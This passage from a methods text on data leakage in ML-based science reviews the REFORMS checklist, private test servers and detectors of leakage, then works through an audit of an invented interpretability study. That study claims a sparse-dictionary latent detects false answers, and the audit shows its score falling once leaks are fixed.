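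*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist of 32 items in eight sections, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. One section covers leakage. Others cover the study's goals, data, code, metrics and limits, because a study can be free of leakage and still overstate where its result applies. Like the info sheets, *REFORMS* does not cover research on new methods, although Kapoor and colleagues say parts of it may help there too.

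They also intend the checklist to add to a field's own standards. One example in interpretability is *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. The table below adapts the three arguments and several REFORMS items to a study of a dictionary or probe. The adaptation is an inference, not part of either source.

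| Topic | Questions for a dictionary or probe study |
|---|---|
| Population | Which model, prompts, property and use does the claim name? Does it extend to other models? |
| Data | Which text trained the dictionary? Who labelled the prompts, and how? Do the test prompts cover every subject and format in the claim? |
| Exclusions | How many prompts did the researchers drop, and how does the method do on them? |
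| Preparation | Which activations supplied the mean and scale for normalisation? |
| Separation | Which items share a person, template or source text, and does the split keep them together? |
| Choices | Which data decided the latent, layer, sparsity and threshold? How many candidates did the researchers try? |
| Legitimate inputs | What can the method use besides the activations? How well does a control with only the text do? |
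| Uncertainty | How many independent groups are in the test data? Does the interval come from resampling them? |

Each answer should point to the file or line of code that supports it. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that nobody can check a sheet without the code, data and computing environment, and that incorrect answers may falsely reassure reviewers. Filling in and judging a sheet also takes expertise, so authors and reviewers who lack it may miss subtle leaks. The sheet's main benefit is that a precise wrong answer is easier to challenge than no answer. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* likewise calls a checklist "far from enough".

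Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the code helps in detecting leakage. They asked a language model to identify leakage in 200 AI-run research projects, half of which had it. The model was right 45.5% of the time with only the paper, slightly worse than guessing, and 80% of the time when it also had the code and logs. They had planted many of the leaks themselves, so natural ones may be harder to find. Even with the code and logs, the model flagged 22% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a leak, only about 30% of its flags would be correct, so a person would still need to check each one.

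### Private test servers

A private test server removes the need to trust some of these answers, because researchers submit their method and the organisers run it on data the researchers never see. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Kaggle, recommend running submissions without network access so that test items can't leak.

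Keeping the test data hidden on a scoring server prevents researchers from fitting a method to the test items or selecting latents on them. It reduces tuning only if the server also limits how often it returns a score, because the gain from luck grows with the number of attempts. Hidden data can still appear in a language model's training data if the organisers took it from the web. Some contests avoid this by collecting the test data after the deadline. An interpretability benchmark could do the same by scoring lie detectors on statements that people write after researchers submit the detectors.

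A server can't fix a leak in the data itself. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the labels. They had also generated the artificial signals at lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny but usable difference. Something similar could happen in a test of truthfulness if people wrote the true statements and a language model wrote the false ones. A server also can't make a narrow set of prompts representative of everything a broad claim covers.

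Keeping test data secret also prevents outsiders from reproducing a score. Sculley and colleagues accept this and put protection from leakage ahead of reproducibility. A scientific claim needs both, and one compromise they describe is to publish half the test set and keep the other half private.

### A worked audit of an invented study

The study in this example and all its numbers are invented. Researchers claim in a paper that one latent in a chat model detects false answers, with an AUC of 0.93. They asked the model five questions about each of 120 people, all in the same wording, and it answered half of the 600 questions incorrectly. They had dictionaries for ten layers, each with 16,384 latents, and reported the latent and layer with the highest AUC on all 600 answers. They then randomly divided the questions into five folds and reported the latent's average AUC across the folds as a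 cross-validated score.

The auditor first writes out the claim: "In this model, on short factual questions, this latent fires more strongly on false answers than on true ones, reliably enough to decide which answers a person should check." The test data should therefore include new people and other kinds of factual questions. The auditor then reruns the published code, gets 0.93 again, and makes one change at a time.

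| Step | AUC (95% interval) | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun as published | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.97) | – |
| Keep each person's questions in one fold | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Choose the latent on training people only | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.04) |
| Choose the layer on validation people | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00) |
| Add a text-only control, which scores 0.74 | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) | None |
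| Test on other subjects and wordings | 0.68 (0.63 to 0.73) | −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Regrouping the split changes nothing at first, because the researchers had already chosen the latent using every question and the folds only divided up its score. Shared people can still matter, as the four possible combinations show.

| Where the latent is chosen | Random folds | Folds grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
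| On all the data | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| On the training folds | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Choosing the latent properly lowers the score by 0.09 with grouped folds but by only 0.04 with random folds, because with random folds the search still favours latents that happen to fire on people the model gets wrong. The auditor reports all four scores because the effect of fixing either fault depends on whether the other has been fixed.

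The published layer still has an advantage, since the researchers picked it by its score on the test questions. For each test fold, the auditor now uses 72 of the 96 training people to find the best latent in every layer and the other 24 to choose the layer. The auditor then searches that layer again using all 96, so that a smaller search sample doesn't lower the new score. The AUC falls to 0.81. The interval for this change just reaches zero, so the effect of choosing the layer is uncertain, but the corrected procedure is still the one to report.

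For the control, the auditor gives a fresh copy of the chat model each question and answer as text and asks how likely the answer is to be false. The copy's AUC is 0.74. The latent's score doesn't change, but its advantage over reading the text is only 0.07, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.13.

The score of 0.81 describes the search procedure, because different folds may have used different latents. Before widening the prompts, the auditor runs the search once on all 120 people and uses the latent it returns for the whole new test. This test has 600 questions, in several wordings, about 300 places, species and historical events, and the model again answers half of the questions incorrectly. The latent scores 0.68 and the control scores 0.66, with an interval for the difference of −0.04 to 0.08.

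A noise test would have missed these problems. When the auditor flips 20% of the labels and reruns the published procedure, including its search, the AUC is 0.75, below the ceiling of 0.80.

Leakage accounts for the fall from 0.93 to 0.81 on questions about people. The further fall to 0.68 comes from testing the broader claim on the prompts it covers. The paper can still claim that, for this model and this wording, its search finds latents that separate false from true answers about new people with an AUC of about 0.81, somewhat better than a reader of the text. For other subjects, it can claim only a weak signal with no clear advantage over reading the text. If it keeps the general claim that the latent detects false answers, it should report the score of 0.68 with it.
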